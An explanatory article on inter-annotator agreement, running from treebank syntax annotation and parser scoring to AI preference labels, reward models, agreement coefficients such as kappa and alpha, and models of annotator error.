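# Inter-annotator agreement and the reliability of human labels, from treebanks to AI preference data

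## What are treebanks, preference labels and gold standards?

Inter-annotator agreement is the rate at which people who label the same data independently give it the same labels. An annotator is anyone who assigns labels to data, such as a linguist marking the subject of a sentence or a contractor choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Researchers use these labels both to train AI systems and to score them, so unreliable labels can harm both training and evaluation. Annotators often disagree, and many researchers treat the agreement rate as an upper limit on how well a system can perform.

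Linguists faced the problem when they began building treebanks, which are collections of sentences labeled with their grammatical structure. Chatbot developers now face it with preference labels, which are records of which of two AI responses a person judged better.

### A sentence and its tree

Universal Dependencies is an open project that maintains one annotation scheme for many languages. An annotator following its conventions would mark the sentence "He eats pizza with a fork" like this:

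| No. | Word | Part-of-speech tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He | PRON (pronoun) | eats | nsubj (subject) |
| 2 | eats | VERB | none | root |
| 3 | pizza | NOUN | eats | obj (object) |
| 4 | with | ADP (preposition) | fork | case (marks the noun's role) |
| 5 | a | DET (determiner) | fork | det |
| 6 | fork | NOUN | eats | obl (how, where or when) |

The part-of-speech tag gives the word's grammatical class in this sentence. "Book" is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book", an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). A word's head is the word it depends on, and the relation names the kind of dependence. Together the heads and relations form a dependency tree, which linguists usually draw as labelled arrows from each head to its dependents. The format requires that one word, the root, has no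 head and that every other word has exactly one.

A phrase is a group of words that behaves as a unit. For example, "three parties from Brooklyn" can come before the verb "arrive", but "from" alone cannot, which Jurafsky and Martin offer as evidence that the four words belong together. Some treebanks mark phrases directly with nested brackets. In a dependency tree, a phrase is a word together with all the words that depend on it, directly or indirectly, so "with a fork" is "fork" plus its dependents "with" and "a".

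That phrase could attach to either the verb or the noun. In the table it attaches to "eats", because a fork is something to eat with. In "He eats pizza with olives", which has the same pattern of words, the phrase attaches to "pizza". Only knowledge of forks and olives can distinguish the two cases, and such knowledge is not always enough. In a 1994 study described in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Ratnaparkhi, Reynar and Roukos gave three experienced treebank annotators a small sample of such cases and asked whether the phrase belonged to the verb or the noun. The annotators matched the treebank's answer 88.2% of the time when they saw only the four key words (for example, "eats pizza with fork") and 93.2% of the time when they saw the whole sentence.

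Some of the remaining mismatches may be slips, by the three annotators or by whoever made the original tree. Other cases have no single correct tree. Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*, give the newspaper phrase "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago" as an example. "Blown ashore" can attach to "boatload" or to "warriors", and the phrase means the same thing either way. Two competent linguists can therefore understand it identically and still draw different trees. The team gave its annotators a special notation for recording both attachments. A plain dependency tree allows "blown" only one head, so the annotator must pick one even without a reason to prefer it.

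### How a treebank trains and scores a parser

Marcus and his two co-authors described the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English that their team at the University of Pennsylvania built between 1989 and 1992. The team wrote guidelines for tags and phrase structure. A program then drafted an analysis of each sentence, and trained annotators corrected the draft. Learning to correct tags took under a month at 15 hours a week. Learning to correct structure took longer, and annotators were still gaining speed after two months. Marcus and colleagues calculated that five part-time annotators, averaging 750 words an hour, could produce about 2.5 million words a year "with each sentence corrected once".

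For most sentences, a single annotator's decision became the official structure. Annotators quickly reread part of the collection and caught gross errors, but they had no time to check every attachment. The team had tags independently corrected twice in only two small groups of texts, and then adjudicated, or settled, the differences. It estimated that well under 1% of those tags were wrong, compared with roughly 3% of tags overall.

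The method has spread widely. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. The next release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026), contains 2.3 million sentences.

A parser is a program that assigns grammatical structure to a sentence. Developers train it on one part of a treebank and test it on a separate part. In one common design, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, the parser scores every possible pairing of a word with a head, converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the best-scoring set of pairings that forms a tree. Training adjusts the parser's weights, sentence by sentence, to make the heads that annotators chose more probable.

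Parsers are usually evaluated by attachment score. The unlabelled score is the share of words to which the parser gives the right head, and the labelled score is the share given both the right head and the right relation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Book me the flight through Houston". Their hypothetical parser makes "me" depend on "flight" instead of "book", and gives "flight" the right head but the wrong relation. Five of the six words have the right head, so the unlabelled score is 5/6. Four have both the right head and the right relation, so the labelled score is 2/3.

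"Right" here means "the same as the treebank". A parser that produces exactly the tree in the table above scores 6/6 against it. If a careless annotator had attached "fork" to "pizza", the same output would score 5/6, and you couldn't tell from the score whether the parser or the annotator had made the mistake.

A gold standard is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a system. The term refers to how the labels are used and does not guarantee their quality. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, accordingly call treebanks "de facto" gold standards, and add that agreement between annotators can help estimate how well a program could perform at best.

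### Preference labels, reward models and AI judges

No guideline like a treebank's defines a good chatbot answer, and nobody has managed to write a formula for one, so developers ask people to compare answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two goldfish poems written by the same language model. One begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the other "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". If the request was for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, only the first poem meets it. A program could then assign the preference label, which marks the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected.

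If the request was only for a short poem about a goldfish, the label depends on taste. Lambert thinks the first poem is better, but another reader might prefer the second, and no guideline makes that choice an error. Lambert points out that even a label everyone accepts is only relative, because the chosen answer may be the less bad of two wrong ones.

The answer scale also affects the label. Some developers offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. An early project at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. Like the linguist with the boatload of warriors, an annotator who saw no difference between the poems still had to choose one. The project then reduced the answers to A or B for training.

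Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as a function of the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. This procedure is called logistic regression. The trained reward model can rate far more responses than people could read, and developers use its scores to make a chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer people chose.

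The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its result. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure and recommends testing the model on pairs kept out of its training, along with other checks. It also notes that real labels are affected by fatigue, differences in expertise and disagreement about values. The formula has no separate term for any of these.

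Testing a reward model on held-out pairs means counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that the person chose. *DualEval* (2026) reports that on 195 coding pairs with a clear human winner, a proprietary reward model picked the winner 73.9% of the time and a public one 57.3%, where guessing would get 50%. One collection of labels can be split between training and testing. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a reward model on part of a set of scientists' preferences and tested it on the rest. For judgements of novelty in biology, the model matched the scientists on 69% of pairs. The best public reward model in the comparison scored 49% on novelty.

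In the same comparison, an AI judge, which is a language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare responses in place of a person, scored 43%. An AI judge needs no training on preference labels, but researchers still use the labels to check it. *CompareDR* (2026), for instance, rates judging methods by their agreement with human preferences on 80 pairs of research reports. One of these methods, OpenRS, has a model write criteria specific to each pair and then compare the reports on each criterion.

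The team building a gold standard from preferences has to decide which ones to include. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with doctoral training independently ranked the responses to each task and agreed 63% of the time. They then discussed the cases on which they differed, which raised agreement to about 85%, and the team discarded the cases that remained unresolved. Discarding disputed items makes the test cleaner, but its scores then cover only the questions on which people could reach agreement. A treebank team cannot discard a disputed word from the middle of a sentence, because every word needs a head.

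### The ceiling claim

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen stated the common form of the claim, that if people can agree on a classification only some percentage of the time, nobody should expect a computer to do better. They searched for the claim's origin with the help of a professional literature service and found many papers that make it but none that cites a source for it. They also found systems that had scored above the agreement rate. Even so, the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin still compares the accuracy of part-of-speech taggers with a "human ceiling" of 97%.

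Researchers also act on the idea that agreement between annotators limits how well a program can perform. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, report that Hill and colleagues judged in 2015 that programs had reached this ceiling on the existing tests of word similarity, and then collected a new set of human ratings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to preference labels. Three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this figure a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.68%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs and little to the model.

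The statements that Boguslav and Cohen collected do not all describe the same limit, so it is unclear what is supposed to stop at 71.4%. Resnik and Lin wrote of a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", while Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote of "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". At least three claims need separating.

On the score reading, human agreement limits the score a system can get against a given set of labels. Richie and colleagues state this as the claim that a system's average agreement with two annotators cannot exceed the annotators' agreement with each other. They suspect that some authors mean only that low agreement predicts low scores, which is a much weaker claim. The limit also depends on whose labels make up the gold standard. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), a study of AI judges on 20 tasks, estimates its upper bound from how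 well single annotators match the group's pooled answers, rather than how well two annotators match each other. A model may exceed this estimate, according to the study.

On the accuracy reading, the limit applies to how often a system is actually correct, whatever the gold standard contains. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) separates accuracy from agreement by assuming that each item has a true label that nobody observes. Agreement between annotators then gives some information about their own accuracy, rather than the system's. If one annotator's being right never makes another less likely to be right, two annotators must agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies, because they agree whenever both are right. The paper uses this to derive an upper bound on their average accuracy, which is about 95% for two annotators who agree on 80% of items. There is no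 matching lower bound, because two people who learned the same mistaken rule could agree on every item and always be wrong. This reading also assumes that a true label exists, which is easy to accept for the fork and harder for the boatload or the goldfish.

On the learning reading, a system cannot do better than the labels it learned from. *Rule Writing or Annotation* describes an experiment in which seven people marked simple noun phrases in text. Measured against the Penn Treebank, their scores ranged from 83.86 to 92.92, where 100 is a perfect match. Programs trained on each person's work scored close to that person, and the paper treats the person's score as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on that person's data. But close scores do not prove that a program could never beat its annotator. The experiment also does not test whether agreement among the seven sets a limit,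 because each score measures one annotator's match with an outside gold standard.

The 71.4% bound on preference labels relies on more than one of these readings. It is a claim about what models can learn from the labels. The paper supports it with a score on held-out labels, then uses it to decide whether the remaining errors come from the model or the data.

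## How is agreement measured when annotators draw sentence structures?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. The 71.4% used as a "practical upper bound" for preference labels is a raw agreement figure. Trees are harder to score, because two annotators can draw most of a tree identically and still differ on part of it. The standard measures were designed for simple labels, and most of the difficulties with trees come from adapting those measures.

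### Raw agreement and chance

Annotators who label at random still agree some of the time. Carletta set out the arithmetic in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), for researchers labelling conversations. Two people who choose at random between two equally common categories agree on 50% of items, or 25% with four categories. If both favour the same one of two categories, using it 95% of the time, they agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items.

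Rare categories make the problem worse. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a search for mentions of gene renaming in a text of over 19,000 words, only about 200 of which qualify. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

Chance-corrected coefficients remove the luck. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

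$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less than chance. Scott's pi (1955) and Cohen's kappa (1960) both use this formula and differ only in $A_e$. Kappa uses each annotator's own rate for each category $k$, while pi uses the pooled rate of both:

$$A_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k) \qquad A_e^{\pi} = \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2$$

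Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so $A_o$ is 0.70. By chance, both would choose "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so $A_e$ is 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.348. Pi uses pooled rates of 35% and 65%, so $A_e$ is 0.545 and pi is about 0.341.

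Human agreement and a system's score can be compared only when both are in the same unit. Accuracy is a share of items, like raw agreement, which is 70% for these annotators. Their kappa of 0.348 therefore does not mean that a system can get at most 35% of the utterances right.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between labels that annotators gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool. If every two different labels are at distance 1, alpha almost equals pi (0.344 in the example). Alpha is closer to pi than to Cohen's kappa because it pools the labels, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates alpha with kappa in this two-annotator case.

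Alpha's main attraction is that it works with almost any measure of distance. In a second example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators use three categories and disagree on 12 of 100 utterances. Pi, which treats every disagreement alike, is 0.80. In six of the 12, one annotator chose "request" and the other chose "check", a neighbouring category. Counting each of those six as half a disagreement gives an alpha of 0.816.

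Carletta also passed on a rule of thumb from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Values above 0.8 count as good reliability, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. The rule came with the caveat that the acceptable level depends on what the labels are for. Krippendorff, the source of the rule, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

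In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) pointed out that kappa and pi can fall on opposite sides of 0.67 for the same labels, and recommended reporting both. Artstein and Poesio prefer to choose a coefficient by purpose. They recommend pi or alpha for testing whether other people following the same guidelines would produce the same labels, because kappa counts part of any consistent difference between the annotators as chance.

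### Why a tree does not fit the formulas

Kappa and pi need a fixed list of categories. They work directly on a two-way choice between AI responses, but a treebank annotator produces a structure instead of choosing from a list. *A chance-corrected measure of inter-annotator agreement for syntax* (Skjærholt, 2014) considered the possible workarounds and rejected them.

Ragheb and Dickinson treated the position of a word's head as the word's category, so one category might be "words whose head is word 24". Word 24 might be a verb in one sentence and a comma in the next, so how often an annotator uses that category doesn't reflect how they analyse language. Bhat and Sharma computed kappa only on the relations, so their score doesn't measure agreement on heads.

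Another option is to treat the whole tree as the label and average the agreement over every pair of trees that two random annotators might draw. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with sentence length. If any word may depend on any other, a sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-1}$ possible trees, not counting relation labels, which is 7,776 trees for six words and a billion for ten.

The calculation would also need a probability for each tree under random annotation. Some parsers can supply probabilities, but they are designed to favour plausible trees. Skjærholt warned that using these probabilities could overstate chance agreement and make annotators look less reliable than they are. Teams that chose different parsing models would also get figures that were not comparable.

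### Parser scores as agreement scores

Most treebank teams avoided the problem by borrowing the scores they already used for parsers. They put one annotator's tree in place of the parser's output and the other's in place of the gold standard. The Prague and Norwegian dependency treebanks reported attachment scores this way. Suppose two annotators analyse "He ate pizza with olives yesterday", and B takes the olives to be part of the eating:

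| Word | A: head, relation | B: head, relation |
|---|---|---|
| He | ate, nsubj | ate, nsubj |
| ate | none, root | none, root |
| pizza | ate, obj | ate, obj |
| with | olives, case | olives, case |
| olives | pizza, nmod (modifies a noun) | ate, obl |
| yesterday | ate, obl | ate, advmod (adverb) |

Five of the six heads match, so the unlabelled attachment score is 5/6, or 83%. Four words match in both head and relation, so the labelled score is 4/6, or 67%. Swapping the annotators leaves both scores unchanged.

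Treebanks that mark phrases with brackets, such as the German NEGRA and TIGER collections and the Arabic Treebank, used bracket F1. This is twice the number of phrases the two trees share, divided by the total number of phrases in both. A's tree for the pizza sentence would have eight phrases in the Penn Treebank's style, and B's would have seven. Only A's tree contains the noun phrase "pizza with olives", and the two trees give "yesterday" different labels. They share six phrases, so F1 is 12/15, or 80%. The same two disagreements therefore give 67% on one measure and 80% on the other, so a difference of that size between two treebanks may come only from the format.

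Agreement scores borrowed from parser evaluation help researchers judge whether human agreement sets a ceiling on parser accuracy. Researchers can compare annotators' labelled attachment score directly with a parser's, because both count the same thing. However, these scores don't correct for chance agreement.

### Counting edits between trees

Skjærholt made the correction by using a distance between trees in alpha. The method first replaces the words in each tree with their relations, so that each node has a label such as "obj", with a blank node at the top. It then finds the tree edit distance, which is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other. When a node is deleted, its children move up to its parent.

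Four operations turn A's tree into B's:

1. Delete "obj" (pizza), so that "nmod" (olives) moves up to the verb.
2. Insert a new "obj" under the verb, with nothing below it.
3. Relabel "nmod" as "obl".
4. Relabel the "obl" of "yesterday" as "advmod".

The disputed olives cost three edits and the disputed adverb costs one. In the labelled attachment score, each cost one word.

Alpha then compares squared distances. $D_o$ is the mean squared distance between trees that different annotators drew for the same sentence. $D_e$ is the mean squared distance between all pairs of trees in the collection, most of which belong to different sentences. Trees for unrelated sentences stand in for random annotation, so nobody has to decide how probable each tree is. Bracket-based distances can't be used here because they only work when both trees cover the same words.

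Skjærholt tried three versions of the distance. With $|x|$ as the number of nodes in tree $x$, they are:

$$\delta_{plain} = TED(x,y)$$
$$\delta_{diff} = TED(x,y) - \big||x|-|y|\big|$$
$$\delta_{norm} = \frac{TED(x,y)}{|x|+|y|}$$

For the olives example, where each tree has seven nodes including the blank one, the distances are 4, 4 and 4/14, or about 0.29.

In the first version, one long modifier can put two otherwise identical trees four edits apart. The second version removes that penalty by subtracting the difference in size, but it also gives a distance of zero between a sentence with an object and one without. This breaks Skjærholt's own condition that only identical trees may have a distance of zero. The third version adjusts for length, since a long tree and a short one are always many edits apart.

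### Testing the measures on artificial errors

Real treebanks cannot show which version is best, because nobody knows how consistent their annotators were. Skjærholt therefore took 100 sentences from the Norwegian Dependency Treebank, treated their trees as correct and introduced random errors into copies of them. Each word had a probability $p$ of receiving a random relation and the same probability of receiving a random new head. The experiment used ten values of $p$, from 0.1 to 1, with ten runs at each.

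The size-difference version's average alpha had already fallen to 15.8% at $p$ = 0.1, and it reached −246% at $p$ = 1. This version put more than 30% of sentence pairs within two edits of each other, so $D_e$ was tiny and small errors lowered alpha sharply. The normalised version was too lenient, and still gave 14.5% when the program had scrambled everything. Skjærholt chose plain alpha, which ended at −6.8%, compared with 0.9% for the labelled attachment score.

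In further runs, the program introduced errors only in the relations or only in the heads. The attachment score fell linearly in both cases, but alpha fell faster when the heads were wrong, as expected from the olives example. Skjærholt considers this a benefit because structure is the larger part of the annotator's job, though a team that mainly needed to know who did what to whom might want wrong relations to count more than wrong heads.

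The 0.9% figure weakens the argument for correcting attachment scores for chance. If random annotators match on about 1% of words, the correction lowers a raw score of 94.0% only to 93.9%. The experiments showed no serious fault in the attachment score, and Skjærholt rejected it mainly on the principle that agreement measures should account for chance.

The principle is more convincing if "chance" means habit rather than scrambling. The word "a" nearly always depends on a noun just after it, and two annotators who had learned only a few such habits would agree on many words without understanding the sentence. The experiments did not measure how many words they would agree on this way.

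### What happened on real treebanks

Skjærholt then applied the measures to sentences that several annotators had analysed. These are the results for the dependency treebanks, with alpha multiplied by 100:

| Data | Sentences | Labelled attachment | Plain alpha | Size-difference alpha | Normalised alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian, set 1 | 130 | 94.0 | 98.4 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| Norwegian, set 2 | 110 | 94.4 | 98.9 | 95.0 | 99.1 |
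| Norwegian, set 3 | 150 | 95.3 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 98.7 |
| Copenhagen, Danish | 162 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 84.7 | 96.2 |
| Copenhagen, English | 264 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 70.7 | 95.0 |
| Copenhagen, Italian | 136 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 55.7 | 89.2 |
| Copenhagen, Spanish | 55 | 78.9 | 86.6 | 48.8 | 85.8 |
| Prague Czech-English | 3,531 | 68.0 | 95.9 | 89.9 | 96.5 |

The measures rank the collections differently. Norwegian set 3 ranks first by attachment score but third by every version of alpha, and Italian scores higher than Spanish on every measure except plain alpha. The change in set 3's rank may be noise, because the Norwegian sets are within about a point of each other on both attachment score and plain alpha, and the results have no confidence intervals.

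That explanation does not fit the Prague data, which come last by attachment score, at 68.0, but fourth by plain alpha, at 95.9. The Prague annotators marked a layer of structure closer to meaning, which omits words with little content and adds nodes for elements the sentence leaves unspoken. Two annotators can therefore end up with different sets of nodes.

The attachment score compares nodes by position, the first with the first and so on. If the annotators produced different numbers of nodes, it cannot compare the trees, so Skjærholt had to leave out 1,178 sentences, a third of the total. If they added the same number of nodes in different places, all the nodes in between are mismatched and count as disagreement. Tree edit distance can handle both cases because inserting and deleting nodes are among its basic operations.

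The 68.0 figure is far too low as an estimate of how often the Prague annotators agreed, but 95.9 does not mean that they agreed on 95.9% of nodes. Plain alpha can be high largely because sentences vary in length. A ten-node tree and a thirty-node tree are at least 20 edits apart, which gives a squared distance of at least 400. If the average squared distance expected by chance is 400, two annotators who differ by four edits on every sentence get an alpha of 1 − 16/400, or 0.96. Neither Prague figure would be a sensible ceiling for a parser.

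In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) retested the three distances on simulated trees whose errors came from a parser's inferior analyses. Plain alpha was again the highest, at 0.877, against 0.863 for the normalised version and 0.842 for the size-difference version. But they argue that alpha is a poor way to choose a distance or to decide whether labels are good enough to use. For one set of translations, alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.45 depending on the distance, so a threshold such as 0.8 does not mean the same thing for every distance.

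Braylan and colleagues propose sigma, which is roughly the share of same-item distances that are smaller than 95% of the distances between different items. On the simulated trees, the normalised distance scores highest on sigma, at 1.00, against 0.96 for the plain distance and 0.92 for the size-difference distance. This reverses Skjærholt's choice, because sigma measures the gap between same-sentence pairs and unrelated ones, while Skjærholt's test measures how steadily a distance responds to growing error. Sigma is easier to explain, but it reached its maximum on trees full of parser errors, so it could hardly distinguish a careful treebank from a mediocre one.

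### Why agreement is not quality

Reliability is still worth measuring because, as Artstein and Poesio put it, if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. Carletta also argued for a single coefficient corrected for chance, partly for the practical reason that four groups of researchers had reported agreement in four incompatible ways. One of these measured how often annotators matched the majority on a yes-or-no question, so the result could never be below 50%.

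Good agreement does not guarantee good labels, because annotators can share a mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, call high chance-corrected agreement "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality gold standard.

To show that it is not necessary, they take two annotators who are each 90% accurate on data where one category covers 95% of items, and calculate a coefficient of −0.053. That calculation wrongly treats the 90% accuracy as the agreement rate. If the annotators err independently and at the same rate on both categories, they agree on 82% of items and kappa is about 0.25. Their point still holds because 0.25 is far below 0.67.

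Artstein and Poesio would defend the low value. When one category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gave, so a low kappa correctly shows that the two do not agree on the rare cases. Both sides are right about the arithmetic. A kappa of 0.25 is acceptable if a team needs mostly correct labels, but not if it is studying the rare category.

A single coefficient can also hide large differences in agreement within the data. Artstein reports that four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies with an alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097, barely above chance, on evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The overall alpha was high because the annotators could easily tell the two kinds of reply apart. An attachment score of 94% could similarly combine near-perfect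 agreement on articles with much weaker agreement on phrases like "with olives".

Small samples also make agreement scores less certain. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for their raw agreement runs from about 72% to 88%. James recommends always reporting such intervals, and notes that there is no accepted scale for judging whether an F1 or edit-distance score is good or bad.

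### Modelling each annotator

Passonneau and Carpenter recommend estimating each annotator's error rates and using them to infer the correct labels. They use a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining patient histories taken by several doctors. It assumes that every item has a true category, that some categories are more common than others, and that each annotator has their own error rates.

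In their worked example, category 1 covers 20% of items and category 2 covers 80%. Three annotators label one item:

| Annotator | Answers 1 when the truth is 1 | Answers 1 when the truth is 2 | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Second | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | 2 |

A majority vote gives category 1. The model multiplies how common each category is by the probability of each annotator's answer:

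- **Category 1:** 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- **Category 2:** 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Category 2 has a probability of 89% because the first two annotators often answer 1 by mistake and category 1 is uncommon. In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the software alternates between estimating the true labels from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the labels until both stabilize.

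Passonneau and Carpenter tried this on the meanings of 45 English words, using about 1,000 sentences for each word. Untrained online workers gave each sentence up to 25 labels. Trained students had earlier labelled the same words, and their alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the words. For 42 of the 45 words, the model nevertheless gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with over 99% probability. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

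Those probabilities depend on the model's assumption that annotators make errors independently. Under that assumption, 25 labels per sentence are usually enough to bring the probability of one label close to 1, but a confusing sentence can mislead many people in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that allowing for difficult items would increase the uncertainty. Artstein doubts that the inferred labels are as good as those of trained annotators. He also points out that the method needs many labels per item, which is practical only for tasks that people can do with little training.

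Later models relax some of the assumptions. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared six models on four datasets in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* and found that those that describe individual annotators generally did better, although some overfitted sparse data. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) added terms for an item's difficulty, how well it separates good annotators from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. All of these models still assume that each item has one correct answer, which is not true of the phrase "boatload of samurai warriors".

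Skjærholt saw "obvious advantages" in annotator models but left applying them to syntax for future work. The Dawid–Skene model requires a fixed list of categories, so it cannot take whole trees as labels. A team could apply it to single decisions, such as whether a phrase attaches to the verb or the noun, but only with several independent annotations of each sentence, and most sentences in the Penn Treebank had just one.

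## How often did expert annotators agree on syntax, and why did they disagree?

Most Penn Treebank sentences had only one annotator, so measuring agreement meant annotating some of them again. Berzak and colleagues re-annotated 300 sentences, containing 7,227 tokens (words and punctuation marks), from the Wall Street Journal section that researchers traditionally reserve for testing parsers.

### Two independent trees for each sentence

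The annotators were five MIT students, three majoring in linguistics and two in engineering with a minor in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then spent five months building a treebank of learners' English, each annotating about 800 sentences and reviewing about as many.

Four of the five worked on each sentence, in roles assigned at random. Two analysed it from scratch, without a parser's draft. The other two each reviewed one of the analyses and corrected anything they disagreed with. Each reviewer worked on a single version, so the two trees stayed independent. These are the agreement rates, leaving out punctuation:

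| What had to match | From scratch | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tag | 94.78% | 95.65% |
| Head (unlabelled attachment) | 93.07% | 94.17% |
| Relation | 92.30% | 94.04% |
| Head and relation (labelled attachment) | 88.32% | 90.33% |

Berzak and colleagues credit the improvement to reviewers removing annotation errors. Review eliminated nearly a quarter of the disagreements about relations, but only about a sixth of those about heads. The share of words with a disagreement about the head, the relation or both fell from 11.68% to 9.67%, or about two words in an average sentence. The scores after review imply that the two trees differed only in the head for 3.7% of words, only in the relation for 3.8%, and in both for 2.1%.

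Errors that the reviewers missed may explain some of the remaining 9.67% disagreement, but probably not all of it. When the same students reviewed each other's analyses of learners' essays, they changed the head or relation of about 5% of words. If they changed a similar share of the newspaper words, they made about ten changes per hundred words across the two versions, yet disagreement fell by only two words per hundred. In that case, many of the changes must have replaced one disputed analysis with another, or corrected a shared mistake in only one version.

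Berzak and colleagues expect that more training, better guidelines and automatic checks could raise agreement above the figures they report. They left the causes of the disagreements for later work.

### Vague rules or fallible annotators

Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson (2006), in *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, distinguished two possible causes of disagreement. The rules may not determine an answer, or annotators may fail to find the answer the rules determine. The paper compares this to measuring the volume of a cloud, which is undefined beyond some level of precision because the cloud's edge is fuzzy. The available instruments may also be too crude to reach that level.

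The ceiling claim holds when annotators disagree because the rules give no answer, since a system cannot be more correct than they are if nothing counts as correct. But if annotators misapply a clear rule, a system that followed it more reliably would be right more often than they are.

To find out which cause matters more, the team used the SUSANNE scheme, a set of very detailed rules for annotating English. It is meant to give every doubtful case a predictable answer, even if linguists might prefer another. It has 333 part-of-speech tags, not counting punctuation. Babarczy and the scheme's author, Sampson, independently tagged about 6,000 words from nine informal documents, such as letters and reports, using software that listed possible tags from an electronic dictionary.

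The expert annotators agreed on 97.4% of items. Merging the tags into 160 groups raised agreement to 98.0%, and merging them into 18 major parts of speech raised it to 98.5%. In more than half of the disagreements (106 of 183), the annotators chose different major parts of speech.

This agreement is higher than the 94.78% that the MIT students reached when tagging from scratch with a much smaller set of tags. The comparison is uneven, because Babarczy and Sampson knew their scheme exceptionally well and had a list of candidate tags on the screen. Their percentage also includes punctuation and paragraph markers, which are easy to agree on. For words alone, it would be about 97%.

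The team then sorted all 183 disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator lacked information | 59 | 32.2% | "Medau" in "Medau Society": a surname or an organisation's name? |
| Misjudgement or slip | 53 | 29.0% | "to" in "to Norman", tagged as if it introduced a verb |
| Unclear status of participles | 29 | 15.8% | "swimming" used as a noun: a noun or a form of the verb? |
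| Experimental set-up | 21 | 11.5% | A word skipped by accident in the software |
| Scheme vague or inconsistent | 15 | 8.2% | "A.G.M." (annual general meeting): a code name or a common noun? |
| Scheme needed a routine extension | 6 | 3.3% | "navy" in "navy linen trousers": a colour or the armed force? |

Only 15 disagreements, or about 2.5 per thousand words, came from flaws in the annotation scheme. Ten of these involved acronyms, on which two passages in the rules conflicted, so one new rule might have settled most of them.

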